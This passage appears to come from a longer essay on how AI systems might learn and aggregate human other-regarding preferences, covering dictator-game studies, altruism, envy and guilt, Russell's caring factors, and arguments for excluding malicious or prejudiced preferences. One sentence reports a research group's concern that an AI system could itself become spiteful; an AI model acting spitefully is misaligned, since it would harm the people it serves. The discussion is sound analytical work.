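In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2026) used curvature of this kind and searched unusually widely for the right function. They had 73 undergraduates play repeated dictator games online in groups of four to eight. Each game offered two outcomes, with all four payoffs drawn at random from 1 to 5, giving 625 possible games. The students alternated between choosing and predicting another player's choice, had eight seconds for each response, and gave about 120 responses each.

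The random payoffs matter because many dictator games divide a fixed sum. In those games, when someone who starts with more helps the other person, they also narrow the gap between them, so altruism and dislike of inequality look the same.

The researchers built 526 candidate utility functions by switching 17 features on and off, such as whether altruism had its own term and whether gains counted in proportion to their size. They scored each function on how well it fit the responses, with a penalty for extra parameters. The winner has seven:

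$$U(A) = w(s_A - s_B)^{\gamma_1} + a(o_A - o_B)^{\gamma_2} - e\max(o_A - s_A, 0)^{\gamma_3} - g\max(s_A - o_A, 0)^{\gamma_3}$$

An exponent above 1 means that large differences get more than proportional weight. The average exponents were 0.83 for a person's own payoff, 1.34 for the other person's and 1.38 for inequality, so the students reacted especially strongly to large gifts and large gaps. Removing the altruism term worsened the score by about 442 points, and a difference of 10 is considered decisive. Six standard functions from earlier research ranked between 255th and 454th.

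However, no single function suited everybody. When the researchers allowed two functions, one that counts gains and losses from a payoff of 3 fit 37 of the 73 students better. Using the winning function for everyone still achieved about 95 per cent of the improvement over chance that they got by choosing the best function for each student.

Stanley and colleagues model how people learn about each other by applying the Bayesian inference described in the first section to the weights, updating after each observed choice. In a separate experiment, 83 people watched four programmed characters make choices and predicted what each would do next. The Bayesian model had a total prediction error of 5,811, compared with 10,684 for a version that never updated and 12,058 for one that used only the latest choice. It also had a lower error than more than 15,000 models that sorted the characters into a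 few types, the best of which had an error of about 8,470, so people seem to judge others' generosity by degree rather than by type.

The next table gives the average weights in the experiment with human players. The last column shows what the students expected of other players before seeing their choices.

| Weight | Students' own choices | What they expected of others |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff (*w*) | 0.68 | 0.46 |
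| Other's payoff (*a*) | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Dislike of being behind (*e*) | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Dislike of being ahead (*g*) | 0.26 | −0.04 |

Stanley and colleagues report that people weighted their own payoff about nine times as heavily as a stranger's. This figure averages the individual ratios of the 30 students who remained after the researchers excluded those with a negative weight on either payoff. A few people with almost no altruism can dominate such an average. For example, four people with a ratio of 2 and one with a ratio of 37 also average nine. The same 30 students put an average of 75.5 per cent of their combined weight on themselves, a ratio of about three to one. Dividing the average weights for all 73 students gives about 14 to one. The students clearly favoured themselves, but a model of human values that used "nine to one" would rely on one of several defensible calculations.

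A third of the students had a negative weight on the other person's payoff, and 11 per cent had a negative weight on their own. The researchers conclude that antisocial preferences are more common than earlier estimates suggest, and that earlier functions often could not represent them. But the students took part for course credit, so they may have given up little they cared about when they acted spitefully. Stanley and colleagues acknowledge that the students also met the same players again and may have been punishing some of them. And because the average altruism weight was so close to zero, a small error could make a slightly kind person appear slightly spiteful.

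An earlier experiment makes the finding less surprising. Fisman and colleagues had 58 people at Berkeley make 50 decisions each, for real money and with anonymous partners. Nearly a third of the allocations they analysed lowered one person's payoff without raising the other's. In nearly three-quarters of those, or roughly a fifth of all the allocations, the partner was the one who lost money. Some of this may not be spite, since someone who cares only about their own payoff has no reason to avoid harming others when that payoff stays the same. Needless harm seems fairly common in these games, but the later study's sample of 73 students can't establish that a third of people are antisocial.

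The identification problem also affects these results. In the linear function, someone with weights of 0.7 on their own payoff, −0.1 on the stranger's, 0 for envy and 0.3 for guilt makes the same choices as someone with weights of 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. Only the first would count as antisocial. In the winning function, such people can be distinguished only by the exponents, which are hard to estimate. When the researchers simulated people with known weights and 60 choices each, the correlation between estimated and true values was 0.86 for altruism and 0.60 for guilt, but only 0.37 for the exponent on inequality.

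They also found that guilt outweighed envy, the reverse of what most earlier studies reported. They checked this with two simplified linear agents, an envious one with an envy weight of 0.75 and a guilt weight of 0.25, and a guilty one with those weights swapped. The guilty agent matched the students better when both agents had a high weight on their own payoff and little altruism, as most students seemed to. The envious agent matched them better when altruism was high and the weight on its own payoff was low. But an envious agent with weights of 0.2 on its own payoff and 0.55 on the stranger's makes exactly the same choices as a guilty agent with weights of 0.7 and 0.05, so the check can't show that guilt outweighs envy. Stanley and colleagues argue that separate envy and guilt terms are enough to identify both, but this isn't true of a linear function with free weights on both payoffs.

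The combined weights are more reliable than the separate ones because they don't depend on how we divide them between altruism, envy and guilt. If we ignore the exponents, a point for the other person was worth about 0.30 to the average student who was ahead and about 0.03 to the average student who was behind. Stanley and colleagues similarly suggest that guilt may be better understood as conditional altruism, a willingness to raise others to one's own level but no further.

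### Choices that leave the other person indifferent

Dziewulski and Woźny (2026), in *On pure altruism*, use no weights and look only at which options people choose. They imagine a parent who picks an outcome for herself and her child and knows exactly how the child ranks the options. Her own ranking can depend on the child's. For example, she might choose the beach if the child loves swimming and the mountains if the child hates it.

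To find out what a parent wants apart from her child's wishes, Dziewulski and Woźny look at her choices between options the child likes equally. If the child doesn't mind where the family goes and the parent picks the mountains, deference to the child can't explain her choice. If she settles all such ties by a single ranking, whatever the child is like, they call that ranking her *core preferences* and interpret it as what she would choose if she had no concern for the child's welfare.

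This requires enough variety among the possible children. Whenever one possible child would prefer the beach and another the mountains, there must also be a possible child who is indifferent, or the parent might never have to settle that tie. The paper's counterexample has three options, *x*, *y* and *z*, and the only tie for any possible child is between *y* and *z*. The parent always acts on the ranking *x*, *y*, *z*. Her choices in ties fit both *x*, *y*, *z* and *y*, *z*, *x* as core rankings, so they don't determine whether her core preferences put *x* first or last.

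Given the core preferences, the parent counts as altruistic if she follows the child's ranking whenever her core preferences agree with it. One parent is more altruistic than another if every child would prefer her choices, whatever that child wants. This definition avoids a mistake researchers can make when they measure generosity by the size of a gift. If a recipient feels terrible about receiving too much, a spiteful donor might give more than a kind one. Dziewulski and Woźny think such recipients are rare, but the example shows why a researcher needs to know what the recipient wants.

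Core preferences can also concern other people. A parent might want her child to learn the piano even though the child doesn't care either way. She would then choose lessons, so her wish for the child would become part of her core preferences. The paper uses both "egocentric" and "paternalistic" for a parent whose choices never respond to what the child wants. The method therefore separates deference to another person's wishes from all other motives, including paternalistic altruism and concern for third parties, such as a grandmother who likes the mountains.

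A developer could still use it to study raters. Suppose some users are equally happy with the fasting schedule and the cautious answer. If a rater consistently picks the cautious answer for them, something other than their wishes must explain her choice. She may care about their health or object to fasting schedules in general, and the developer would need to ask her which. The developer would also have to know that the users were indifferent, which is hard to learn from two lines of text.

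### When preferences split cleanly

A designer who wants to keep the self-regarding part of someone's preferences and remove the rest needs utility to be a sum,

$$U(s,o) = f(s) + h(o)$$

where *f* depends only on the person's own outcome and *h* only on other people's. The outcomes needn't be points. For a rater, *s* could be how her own assistant answers questions about fasting and *o* how everyone else's does.

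In *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* (1965), Peter Fishburn worked out when such a sum exists. *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (Mori, 2026) applies his result to preferences about other people. The result assumes that the person ranks gambles by their average utility. The sum then exists exactly when the person is indifferent between any two gambles that give the same odds for the person's own outcomes and the same odds for other people's, even if the gambles pair those outcomes differently.

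A coin toss makes this testable. In one gamble, Nadia and a stranger both get a prize if the coin lands heads, and neither does if it lands tails. In the other, Nadia gets the prize on heads and the stranger gets it on tails. Each of them has a one-half chance in both gambles, so if her utility splits cleanly, Nadia must be indifferent between them. Write 1 for getting the prize and 0 for not getting it. Indifference means that

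$$\tfrac12 U(1,1) + \tfrac12 U(0,0) = \tfrac12 U(1,0) + \tfrac12 U(0,1)$$

Doubling both sides and rearranging gives *U*(1,1) − *U*(0,1) = *U*(1,0) − *U*(0,0). This means getting the prize adds the same amount to Nadia's utility whether or not the stranger has one. If this holds for every pair of outcomes, we can construct the two parts. Let *f*(*s*) be *U*(*s*,0), and let *h*(*o*) be *U*(0,*o*) − *U*(0,0). They add up to *U*(*s*,*o*), and any other two parts that do so differ from these only by a constant moved from one part to the other.

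Envy and guilt violate the condition. With the linear function, the gamble that gives both people or neither a prize has an average utility of (*w* + *a*)/2. The gamble that gives exactly one person a prize always leaves somebody ahead, so its average is lower by (*e* + *g*)/2. Nadia will therefore prefer the first gamble if she has any envy or guilt and neither weight is negative. The sum *e* + *g* stays the same when a researcher trades altruism against guilt and envy as in the earlier table, so what the coin toss measures doesn't depend on which of those sets of weights the researcher chooses.

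When the test fails, there is no self-regarding part for a designer to extract. Suppose Nadia has an envy weight of 0.2, a guilt weight of 0.6 and a weight of 1 on her own payoff. Her own prize adds 0.4 to her utility if the stranger has none, because she feels guilty about being ahead, and 1.2 if the stranger already has one, because it also removes her envy. Both figures depend on what the stranger has, so neither is what the prize is worth to her apart from other people.

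Someone can pass the test and still care a great deal about others. As Mori points out, the condition even allows a concern for fairness among other people. It rules out only a concern for how one's own outcome compares or combines with theirs, but that kind of concern is common. A rater might accept restrictions on her own assistant only if everyone else has them too. In Mori's example, a student's preference for a school may depend on who else will go there.

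The condition can also hold even when the choices don't reveal the two parts. Suppose a developer asks only about rules that apply to everybody, including the rater, so that either everyone's assistant gives fasting schedules or nobody's does. The condition then holds automatically, because two gambles with the same odds for the rater are the same gamble. But both splits from the first section still fit the data, and they differ on which answer the raters want for themselves.

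Mori shows that the split can be determined only between outcomes connected by a chain of possible steps, where each step changes either the person's own outcome or other people's, but not both. Going from a schedule for everyone to a schedule for no one therefore requires an intermediate outcome in which only the rater's assistant differs. Questions that change one person's outcome at a time, as in the last section, provide that outcome, but an ordinary comparison of two general policies does not.

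### The same choices for different reasons

Suppose a researcher has solved all these problems and knows that Nadia's utility is *s* + 1.5*o*, with no envy or guilt. The part about the stranger is then 1.5*o*, but Nadia could still be acting from either of Sen's two motives. One is sympathy, in which the stranger's gains make her better off, so her welfare might also be *s* + 1.5*o*. The other is commitment, in which she helps even though it lowers her own welfare. Her welfare might then be just *s*, and she might count the stranger's points only because she thinks she should. Choosing (3,3) over (5,1) would raise her welfare from 6.5 to 7.5 in the first case and lower it from 5 to 3 in the second.

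She would make the same choices with the same probabilities under both accounts, in every dictator game and every gamble, so observing her choices doesn't change a Bayesian learner's odds between them. Mixtures fit just as well, so her welfare could be *s* + *co* for any *c* between 0 and 1.5. Ruth's gift to the eye charity raises the same problem. We can infer from her choice that her pleasure in giving and her commitment to the patients together outweighed the 8 units she lost, but not whether they were worth 3 and 6 or 6 and 3.

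An altruism weight measures how much other people's outcomes influence someone's choices. That is enough for an assistant that has to carry out that person's aims, but it doesn't show whether the preference is pertinent. The self-regarding part doesn't measure welfare either, since it can include the whim about coins or a father's wish to stay healthy for his children's sake.

To separate the motives, a researcher needs situations in which they lead to different choices, such as one where people can avoid the decision. Before Nadia chooses between (3,3) and (5,1), the researcher could offer her 4 points to leave, in which case the stranger gets 1 and never learns that she had a choice. If she shares out of sympathy, she will stay, because sharing is worth 7.5 to her and leaving only 5.5. If she shares only because she thinks it wrong to take more when the decision is hers, she may take the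 4 points rather than stay and end up with 3. The offer would detect commitments that apply only when someone has to decide, but not a commitment to the stranger's doing well, because a person with that commitment would also stay.

A researcher could also remove the choice by assigning (3,3) or (5,1) at random, telling people the result and asking how well off they feel. Sympathetic people with a high altruism weight should feel better off with (3,3), while people who act purely from commitment should feel better off with (5,1). This would provide evidence about welfare that doesn't depend on what people choose. But their answers would reflect only what they know and feel, so this method comes close to assuming the awareness test and would miss the loss of the businessman whose family secretly despises him.

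Including a third person's payoff can also help estimate the two parts. In *Equity and Efficiency Tradeoffs in Other-Regarding Preferences*, Bos, Drupp and colleagues (2026) told participants that they would receive 25, 50 or 75 tokens whatever they decided, then let them divide other tokens between two people. These choices show what people want for others when they give up nothing themselves. In other tasks, participants could trade their own income against other people's, which shows how much they would give up.

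Even so, in preliminary results from Bos and colleagues, two or more of the models tested explained the choices equally well for 67 of 156 participants. The researchers also asked participants to write down how they had decided. Stated reasons can be wrong, but a researcher could check them by asking people for whose sake they shared and later assigning the same people outcomes by lot. If those who say they shared for their own sake also feel better off when the lottery gives them (3,3), their answers deserve more trust.

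## Whether to exclude malicious, envious and prejudiced preferences

Suppose a system has to decide whether to publish a man's private messages. If it does, he would lose 4 units of well-being. Three onlookers dislike him, and each gains half as much as he loses, which is 2 units. The total is 6 − 4 = 2, so a system that maximises total well-being will publish the messages. If the designer excludes the gains that come from malice, the total is −4 and the messages stay private.

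Even mildly malicious onlookers could outweigh the man's loss if there were enough of them. If each valued the loss at a hundredth of its size, 101 would be enough, and a large website could reach that many in minutes. Mild ill will may be fairly common, since a third of the students in Stanley and colleagues' dictator games put a negative weight on the other player's payoff, although the stakes were low.

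Any system that adds up utilities, whether to promote welfare or to set a policy, therefore needs a rule about whether to count the onlookers' 6 units.

### Russell's caring factors

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), proposes that AI systems should aim to satisfy human preferences, should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and should learn about them from behaviour. For a world of two people, Alice and Bob, he defines each person's utility as their own well-being plus a "caring factor" times the other's. In symbols,

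$$U_A = W_A + C_{AB}W_B, \qquad U_B = W_B + C_{BA}W_A$$

Here *W* is *intrinsic well-being*, which covers things such as shelter, warmth and safety that are desirable without reference to anyone else's life. Russell acknowledges a dispute over whether preferences divide so neatly, and sets it aside. A robot that serves both people maximises the total, which rearranges to

$$U_A + U_B = (1 + C_{BA})W_A + (1 + C_{AB})W_B$$

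Each person's well-being therefore has a weight of 1 plus the sum of other people's caring factors towards them. In the messages example, three factors of −0.5 reduce the man's weight to −0.5. When a person's weight is negative, the robot raises the total by making that person worse off, so it has reason to harm the man in other ways besides publishing his messages.

Russell calls a negative caring factor *negative altruism*. Unlike a greedy Alice, who takes Bob's share because she wants it, a negatively altruistic Alice is happier when Bob does worse, even if she gets nothing. Russell thinks designers may reasonably put a "(cautious) thumb on the scales" against such preferences. In his slides *Provably Beneficial AI*, also from 2019, he is blunter, writing "Zero out negative-altruism preferences" and giving sadism, pride and envy as examples. The simplest way to do this is to replace every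 negative caring factor with zero, which restores the man's weight to 1.

Pride and envy are on the list because they work much like sadism in the formula. Suppose Bob envies Alice, and each unit by which she is ahead costs him *e* units. Then

$$U_B = W_B - e(W_A - W_B) = (1+e)W_B - eW_A$$

Alice's well-being has a negative weight, just as it would if Bob were a sadist. Russell believes these motives cause negative altruism much more often than sadism does. He retells a story from the economist Jeffrey Sachs, who met a farmer in Bangladesh after a major flood. The farmer had lost his house, his fields, all his animals and one of his children, but he said he was pretty happy because his neighbour had lost his wife and all his children.

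The formula also shows that "zero out" is ambiguous for envy. If the designer deletes only the negative term, Bob's own well-being keeps a weight of 1 + *e*, so the robot favours him more the more envious he is. To avoid this, the designer has to remove the whole comparison, which requires knowing *e*. As with the dictator games, choices alone may not distinguish envy from weaker altruism.

Russell raises this difficulty himself. In the book he is more hesitant to exclude pride and envy than sadism, and says they may be essential to self-esteem. People also want many *positional goods*, which are valuable partly because other people lack them. An Olympic medal would mean little if every runner got one, so a system that gave no weight to pride would miss much of what an athlete trains for.

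Russell doesn't seem to regard the matter as settled, since his later essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* lists the preferences of "evil individuals" and positional goods among the open research problems. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, the Center on Long-Term Risk makes a related suggestion, to filter out human feedback that could select for spite during training. The group worries that an AI system might become spiteful itself, whereas Russell's robot has no spite but serves spiteful people. The group considers the risk that a less spiteful system would be easier to exploit, but doesn't think this makes the filtering harmful overall.

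A reader of Russell's book asks in the forum post *Help Understanding Preferences And Evil* how a system that learns from human behaviour could avoid learning to lie, steal and cheat. Russell's answer is that a machine can learn what sadists want without behaving like one. But the reader objects that if ethics constrains what the system learns, behaviour is no longer the "ultimate" source of information, as Russell's third principle claims. The objection applies to the zeroing rule. Behaviour may show that a caring factor is −0.5, but it takes a moral argument to show that the system should treat it as zero.

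### Sympathy and laundering

Russell gets his moral argument from the economist John Harsanyi, whose *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977) defends a form of utilitarianism based on people's own preferences. Harsanyi corrects those preferences for false beliefs, careless reasoning and passing emotion. But a well-informed and clear-headed person can still be a sadist, so he also excludes "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice".

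His reason is that utilitarians' duties to other people rest on general goodwill and human sympathy. Goodwill towards one person can't oblige anybody to help that person hurt someone else out of malice. The malicious person stays in the moral community, but their hostile preferences don't count. The onlookers' health, comfort and freedom would therefore count in full, and only their wish for the man's loss would be excluded.

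This is a good reason for someone who shares Harsanyi's view of where the duty comes from, but it has less force for someone who thinks satisfaction is good wherever it occurs. Harsanyi cites the philosopher J. J. C. Smart for the contrary view that no pleasure is bad in itself, and that sadism repels people because sadists invariably do harm. Harsanyi also admits that he has no general test for which interests are legitimate, and says that a satisfactory one would be a major step forward.

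In *Laundering preferences*, first published in 1986, the political theorist Robert Goodin looks for reasons within people's own preferences for excluding some of them. He distinguishes *input filters*, which keep some preferences out of the calculation, from *output filters*, which rule out certain decisions whatever people want. Most rights are output filters. A right to privacy would keep the man's messages private even if the onlookers' malicious preferences were counted. The developer of a language model can likewise drop spiteful ratings from the training data, or keep them and forbid certain outputs.

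Goodin prefers input filters, partly because a government that counts contempt for someone and then overrules it has already shown that person disrespect. Counting malice can also affect the choice among the options that the rules still allow. If a rule forbids publishing the messages, the system might instead put the man at the back of a queue.

Some of Goodin's reasons for excluding these preferences are straightforward. People may agree to give up meddlesome preferences if everyone else does the same. Someone ashamed of their jealousy may wish they didn't feel it, so a system that ignores it respects what they want on reflection. Goodin also borrows an argument from Hegel's account of the master and the slave. A sadist enjoys humiliating a person more than kicking a dog because people have a recognised dignity, so his desire implies a wish for public policy to respect that dignity.

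The argument about the sadist proves little, because he may need society to respect people in general and still want an exception for one victim. The argument from shame also fails for a bigot who doesn't want to be different. Goodin accepts that these internal grounds may not justify all the filtering people want, and that people may have to appeal to other ideals.

He also points out that people launder their own preferences when they make decisions together. Anthropologists who studied village meetings in Thailand found that villagers often voted on public works differently from how they had said they would, because they gave community concerns more weight during the discussion. A developer setting a policy could likewise have people discuss it and give their reasons, instead of collecting private clicks, though some would only find a more respectable reason for the same vote.

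### Why a smaller weight is not enough

Giving malicious preferences a low weight, to avoid deleting anyone's preferences, fails for reasons that Chang (2000) explains in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a majority so prejudiced that just knowing a small minority is present upsets them, and noted that a utilitarian calculation might favour removing the minority. R. M. Hare, also a philosopher, accepted that a Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews ought to prevail if it were strong enough to outweigh all their suffering. But he thought it obvious that no actual Nazi had desires that strong, and that ordinary moral intuitions are a poor guide to far-fetched cases.

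Chang replies that the sum will favour the haters if they outnumber their victims by enough, however mild the hatred and however terrible the suffering. Harsanyi made the same point in 1988. Cutting the weight of malice by 90 per cent in the messages example only raises the number of onlookers needed from 3 to 21. The problem also arises in realistic cases, since prejudice could tip a close decision about immigration or trade.

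Chang also describes Sen's example of two ways a poorer person could gain at a richer person's expense. The government either redistributes some of the richer person's wealth or lets the poorer person torture the richer one for pleasure. Sen gives both outcomes the same utilities, so anyone who judges only by utility must call them equally good. To distinguish them, a system needs information about where the satisfaction comes from.

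### Dropping ill will while keeping goodwill

Russell's rule removes negative caring factors and keeps positive ones. Suppose Bob has a caring factor of 0.5 towards Alice, and she has none towards him. Alice's well-being then has a weight of 1.5 and Bob's has a weight of 1, so the robot will tend to leave Bob, the kinder person, with less. Russell admits that this may seem grossly unfair, but argues that Bob would be at peace with it in this model, and asks readers who find that unrealistic to imagine that Alice is Bob's newborn daughter. The example works well for a baby but is much less reassuring if Alice is a selfish wife.

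Counting goodwill can also hurt people nobody dislikes. Suppose a woman has three friends who each have a caring factor of 0.5 towards her. If she loses 4 units, the loss counts as 10, because each friend's concern adds 2. If a man without friends loses 9 units, the loss counts as only 9. A robot that had to impose one of these losses would therefore impose the man's.

In many decisions, favouring one group leads to the same choices as disliking another. Colin, from the earlier example, doesn't want AI assistants to send large sums abroad. Suppose he and two friends also want an operation worth 4 units to go to a local patient rather than a foreign one. They might each have a caring factor of 0.5 towards the local patient and 0 towards the foreign one, or 0 towards the local patient and −0.5 towards the foreign one. Either way, each prefers the local operation by 2 units.

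| Total value of each operation | They favour the local patient | They dislike the foreign patient |
|---|---|---|
| Everything counted | Local 10, foreign 4 | Local 4, foreign −2 |
| Ill will set to zero | Local 10, foreign 4 | Local 4, foreign 4 |
| Ill will and goodwill set to zero | Local 4, foreign 4 | Local 4, foreign 4 |

If the designer removes only ill will, the foreign patient's chances depend on whether the choice came from ill will or favouritism, which the choice itself can't reveal. A question that changed only the foreign patient's outcome could help identify the motive, but the patient would still be at a disadvantage if it was favouritism.

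The economist Ng argues that social evaluation should ignore both altruism and malice where they make people's preferences diverge from their own welfare. By itself, this rule would still count any pleasure the onlookers take in the man's loss, because pleasure is part of their welfare.

Harsanyi's argument partly supports the asymmetry, since helping someone be kind doesn't require ill will towards anybody. This gives an assistant good reason to carry out Ruth's gift and refuse to help a spiteful user. It doesn't explain why a patient with many admirers should outrank one with none. The objection that adding up preferences about other people counts one person's interest several times also applies to affection.

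### Equal concern and Hart's reply

Dworkin would leave out all external preferences, whether kind or hostile. As Chang reports, he thinks utilitarianism is appealing because it treats everyone's wishes equally. If external preferences count, a person's chances depend on how much others respect or like them and their way of life, as well as on competing needs. A policy that wins because of those preferences can't be justified to its victims as treating them as equals.

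The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart answered Dworkin's complaint about double counting by arguing that ignoring people's external preferences is a form of "undercounting", and so denies equal concern to the people who hold them. One of Ruth's strongest wishes would be ignored, while nearly all of a selfish neighbour's would count. Chang thinks that Dworkin's complaint persuades only people who have already decided that external preferences shouldn't count. Dworkin later said that he meant "double counting" as a summary of his argument, not as the argument itself.

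Hart's objection is strong if the sum is meant to give everyone an equal say, but weaker if it measures how well people's lives are going. In the second case, Ruth's own life still counts fully when we exclude her wish for the patients, and the patients count in their own right. Everything that happens to the onlookers also still counts fully.

Dworkin also argues that a utilitarian can't consistently treat a Nazi's wish as one more taste to satisfy, because the Nazi wants the preferences of Aryans to count for more and those of Jews for less, while utilitarianism holds that everyone's count equally. Chang replies that a utilitarian can reject a theory and still count the satisfaction of people who believe it. This is consistent, but it means that utilitarians would partly be counting political opinions, and would make some people worse off to please believers in a theory that utilitarians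 think is false. Dworkin's argument would also exclude wishes based on egalitarian theories that compete with utilitarianism, such as John Rawls's.

Personal and external motives are often mixed. In Dworkin's example, a state law school excludes black applicants. A white applicant may support the policy because it improves his own chances, because he despises black people, or both. A researcher could ask whether he would still support it if his own place were guaranteed. But suppose he also wants white classmates because he would feel uneasy around black ones. This preference is about his own experience at the school, but he wouldn't have it without the prejudice. Excluding only his external preferences would therefore still count it.

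Dworkin's remedy is to give people rights that block decisions likely to have come from external preferences. Goodin criticises this approach for filtering decisions rather than preferences, but here that is an advantage, because a rule against racial exclusion protects black applicants without anyone having to work out each white applicant's motives.

Russell's rule would miss some prejudice for a different reason. A man who thinks women shouldn't fly planes may still wish women well. His caring factor towards a female pilot he wants to ground could therefore be positive, and the rule only sets negative caring factors to zero.

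### Painful envy and justified resentment

Envy can cause real suffering. Suppose Alice has 10 units of well-being and Bob has 4, and envy reduces Bob's well-being by 0.25 units for each unit of the gap, or 1.5 in all. If the misery keeps him awake at night, it is hard to see why it shouldn't count toward his welfare just because envy caused it. Counting it need not hurt Alice. Raising Bob by 2 units adds 2.5 to the total, because it also narrows the gap, while lowering Alice by 2 reduces the total by 1.5.

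But if five people are in Bob's position, lowering Alice's wellbeing by 2 units relieves 2.5 units of misery and increases total wellbeing. A designer could treat Bob's misery as a reason to help him but never as a reason to make Alice worse off. Williams suggests a stricter rule for prejudice, under which a utilitarian ignores any discomfort that people feel only because they hold views that are irrational by utilitarian standards. The prejudiced majority's distress would then not count, even if it was real.

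Resentment needs different treatment because it can be a response to injustice. Suppose a nurse learns that a colleague earns more for the same work, and wants the gap closed even if the only way is to cut the colleague's pay. In the formula, her preference looks the same as that of someone who can't bear other people's success. Harsanyi lists resentment alongside sadism, and Russell names it with envy as a source of negative altruism.

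Russell's example shows what could be lost by deleting resentment. He says that if Bob resented having less than selfish Alice, the model would need another term. But a designer who added that term and then set ill will to zero would remove perhaps the only sign in the data that the division was unfair. A better system would treat resentment as a complaint to investigate, because what the nurse is owed depends on whether the two jobs really are the same, and hardly at all on how angry she is.

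The designer also has to decide what counts as malice. *Sadism and s-risks from first principles* defines sadism as an intrinsic preference for more suffering, including when the person believes the suffering is deserved. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* separates spite, envy and malice from "altruistic punishment", which means punishing someone for violating a social norm. Suppose a victim of fraud would pay to see the culprit in prison, with no hope of getting her money back. If she wants him to suffer because he deserves it, she is a sadist under the first definition, but under the second her preference could count as altruistic punishment. A developer who tells annotators to discard "malicious" ratings has to choose between these definitions or let each annotator choose.

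### A fixed moral floor

A system could also apply the same limits to everybody instead of judging their motives. In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (June 2026), Kazeev and Phan argue for a "non-negotiable floor" beneath all adaptation to people's preferences. They say a system should pursue competence within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Above that floor, it can adapt to local customs and to legitimate disagreements, such as whether to favor growth or conservation.

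They accept that the floor excludes "a vast array of actual human preferences". They note, for example, that roughly 30 per cent of adults worldwide believe physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly, and that countries where majorities reject homosexuality together have well over two billion adults. Some of their evidence is weaker. They report that 68 per cent of Europeans agree that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to obtain certain public services, but someone can agree with that and still deplore it.

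Critics can object that the floor is itself a set of Western values presented as neutral. Kazeev and Phan grant that any defence they offer comes from a tradition, but reply that each part of the floor can be judged by something other than popularity. They judge accuracy against reality, competence by outcomes, honesty by what the system itself represents as true, and lawfulness by whether rules apply predictably. Critics can also object that only people's preferences can give a system democratic legitimacy. Kazeev and Phan answer that majorities have often endorsed discrimination, and that in practice, training on preferences follows whichever annotators the budget covered.

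Their reply is convincing for preferences that rest on factual mistakes. A parent who believes that hitting a child is necessary may be wrong about its effects, and an accurate system can explain why. But the onlookers needn't be mistaken about anything. They know what publication would do to the man and want it for that reason. If publishing is legal, a system could help them do it competently, accurately and honestly.

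The floor has a similar gap for prejudice. Kazeev and Phan class a value as a legitimate trade-off if no external standard makes one side correct and neither side violates the floor. They say that values such as gender roles have no external standard, so many views about gender roles could qualify, and a system would then adapt to them. They clearly don't want this, since they object to a system that reproduces a population's misogyny. A predictably enforced law against same-sex relationships could also meet their definition of lawfulness, which doesn't require a law to be just.

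So the floor can't exclude malice or prejudice without a further moral premise, such as equal concern for everyone a decision affects. Kazeev and Phan want developers to publish the floor and the reasons for it, and to let the people it affects challenge it. For that to work here, the reasons would have to include the moral premise. If they listed only accuracy, competence, honesty and law, someone who rejects the premise couldn't tell what to challenge.

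## Adding up preferences across people

Even after removing every malicious preference, a designer can get two different totals from the same people. Suppose a clinic has one dose of a medicine that would help either Dana or Eli. Dana would gain 4 units of well-being from it and Eli would gain 5. Two of Dana's friends each value her gain at half its size, or 2 units, and nobody else values Eli's gain. If the clinic adds up everything these four people want, Dana gets the dose by 8 to 5. If it counts only what each person would get for themselves, Eli gets it by 5 to 4.

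Critics call the larger total *double counting*, because Dana's recovery counts once for her own sake and again for each friend who cares about it. Eli loses the dose because he has fewer friends, even though nobody in the example wishes him harm.

### When concern for others cancels out

Friendship changes the result only because people share it unevenly. Suppose there are *n* people, *u*ⱼ is what person *j* gets for themselves, and everybody gives everybody else's gain the same weight *a*. Person *i*'s full utility is then

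$$U_i = u_i + a\sum_{j \neq i} u_j$$

When we add this up over everyone, each *u*ⱼ appears once with a weight of 1, in *j*'s own utility, and *n* − 1 times with a weight of *a*, in everyone else's. So

$$\sum_i U_i = \big[1 + (n-1)a\big]\sum_j u_j$$

The bracket multiplies every option's total by the same number. As long as that number is positive, the options rank as they would if everyone were selfish. If all four people in the example gave each other a weight of one half, the bracket would be 2.5, and Eli would get the dose by 12.5 to 10.

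The weights don't have to be equal, as long as everyone receives the same total concern. If Eli had a brother who valued Eli's gain at its full size, that would balance Dana's two friends, and Eli would win by 10 to 8. But if ill will is strong enough (with four people, a shared weight below −1/3), the bracket becomes negative, and a system that maximised the total would choose whatever was worst for the people themselves.

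People might also care about each other's full utility, including the pleasure others take in caring. If (*n* − 1)*a* is below 1, the total is then the selfish total divided by 1 − (*n* − 1)*a*, so the ranking again stays the same.

In practice, some people have large families and others have nobody, so a designer can't rely on concern balancing out.

### Counting benefits but not costs

Economists met this problem in surveys that ask people what they would pay for public goods such as cleaner air. In *Is Sympathy an Economic Value?*, Milgrom (1993) argued that economists should add up only what people would pay for benefits to themselves, because including anything more would be double counting.

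*Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society* (Bergstrom, 2004) cites a survey in Greensboro, North Carolina, in which people said they would pay about five times as much to reduce a hazard for everyone in the state as to reduce it for themselves alone. Respondents may have exaggerated their generosity, but most of the measured benefit came from concern for other people.

Bergstrom's example shows how counting that concern can leave everyone worse off. A couple who keep separate budgets could move to a larger flat, with a study for her and a lounge for him, for an extra $250 a month. Each would pay $100 for their own room and, out of affection, $50 for the other to have theirs. The benefits seem to come to $300, so they move and split the extra rent. Each now pays $125 for a room worth $100 to them, a loss of $25. Each also feels the other's loss at half its size, or $12.50, so each is worse off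 by $37.50. Their mistake was to count the pleasure each takes in the other's room without subtracting the regret each feels at the other's share of the rent. The move makes sense only if the extra rent is below $200, the sum of what the rooms are worth to the people who will use them.

Bergstrom proves a general version of this for people who care about others according to what those others want for themselves. If a project's private benefits exceed its cost, it can be paid for in a way that makes everyone better off, taking their altruism into account. But a project that fails this private test can also make everyone better off. Suppose a rich man values each dollar his poor neighbour gains at $1.50. A project that costs him $10 and is worth $8 to her fails the test, but both of them want it, because he values her gain at $12. He would do better by giving her the $10, which he would value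 at $15. Bergstrom therefore also considers cases where no such transfer would benefit everyone. In those cases, under some technical assumptions, if people's private values for a little more of a public good add up to less than the cost of providing it, no increase in the good could make everyone better off.

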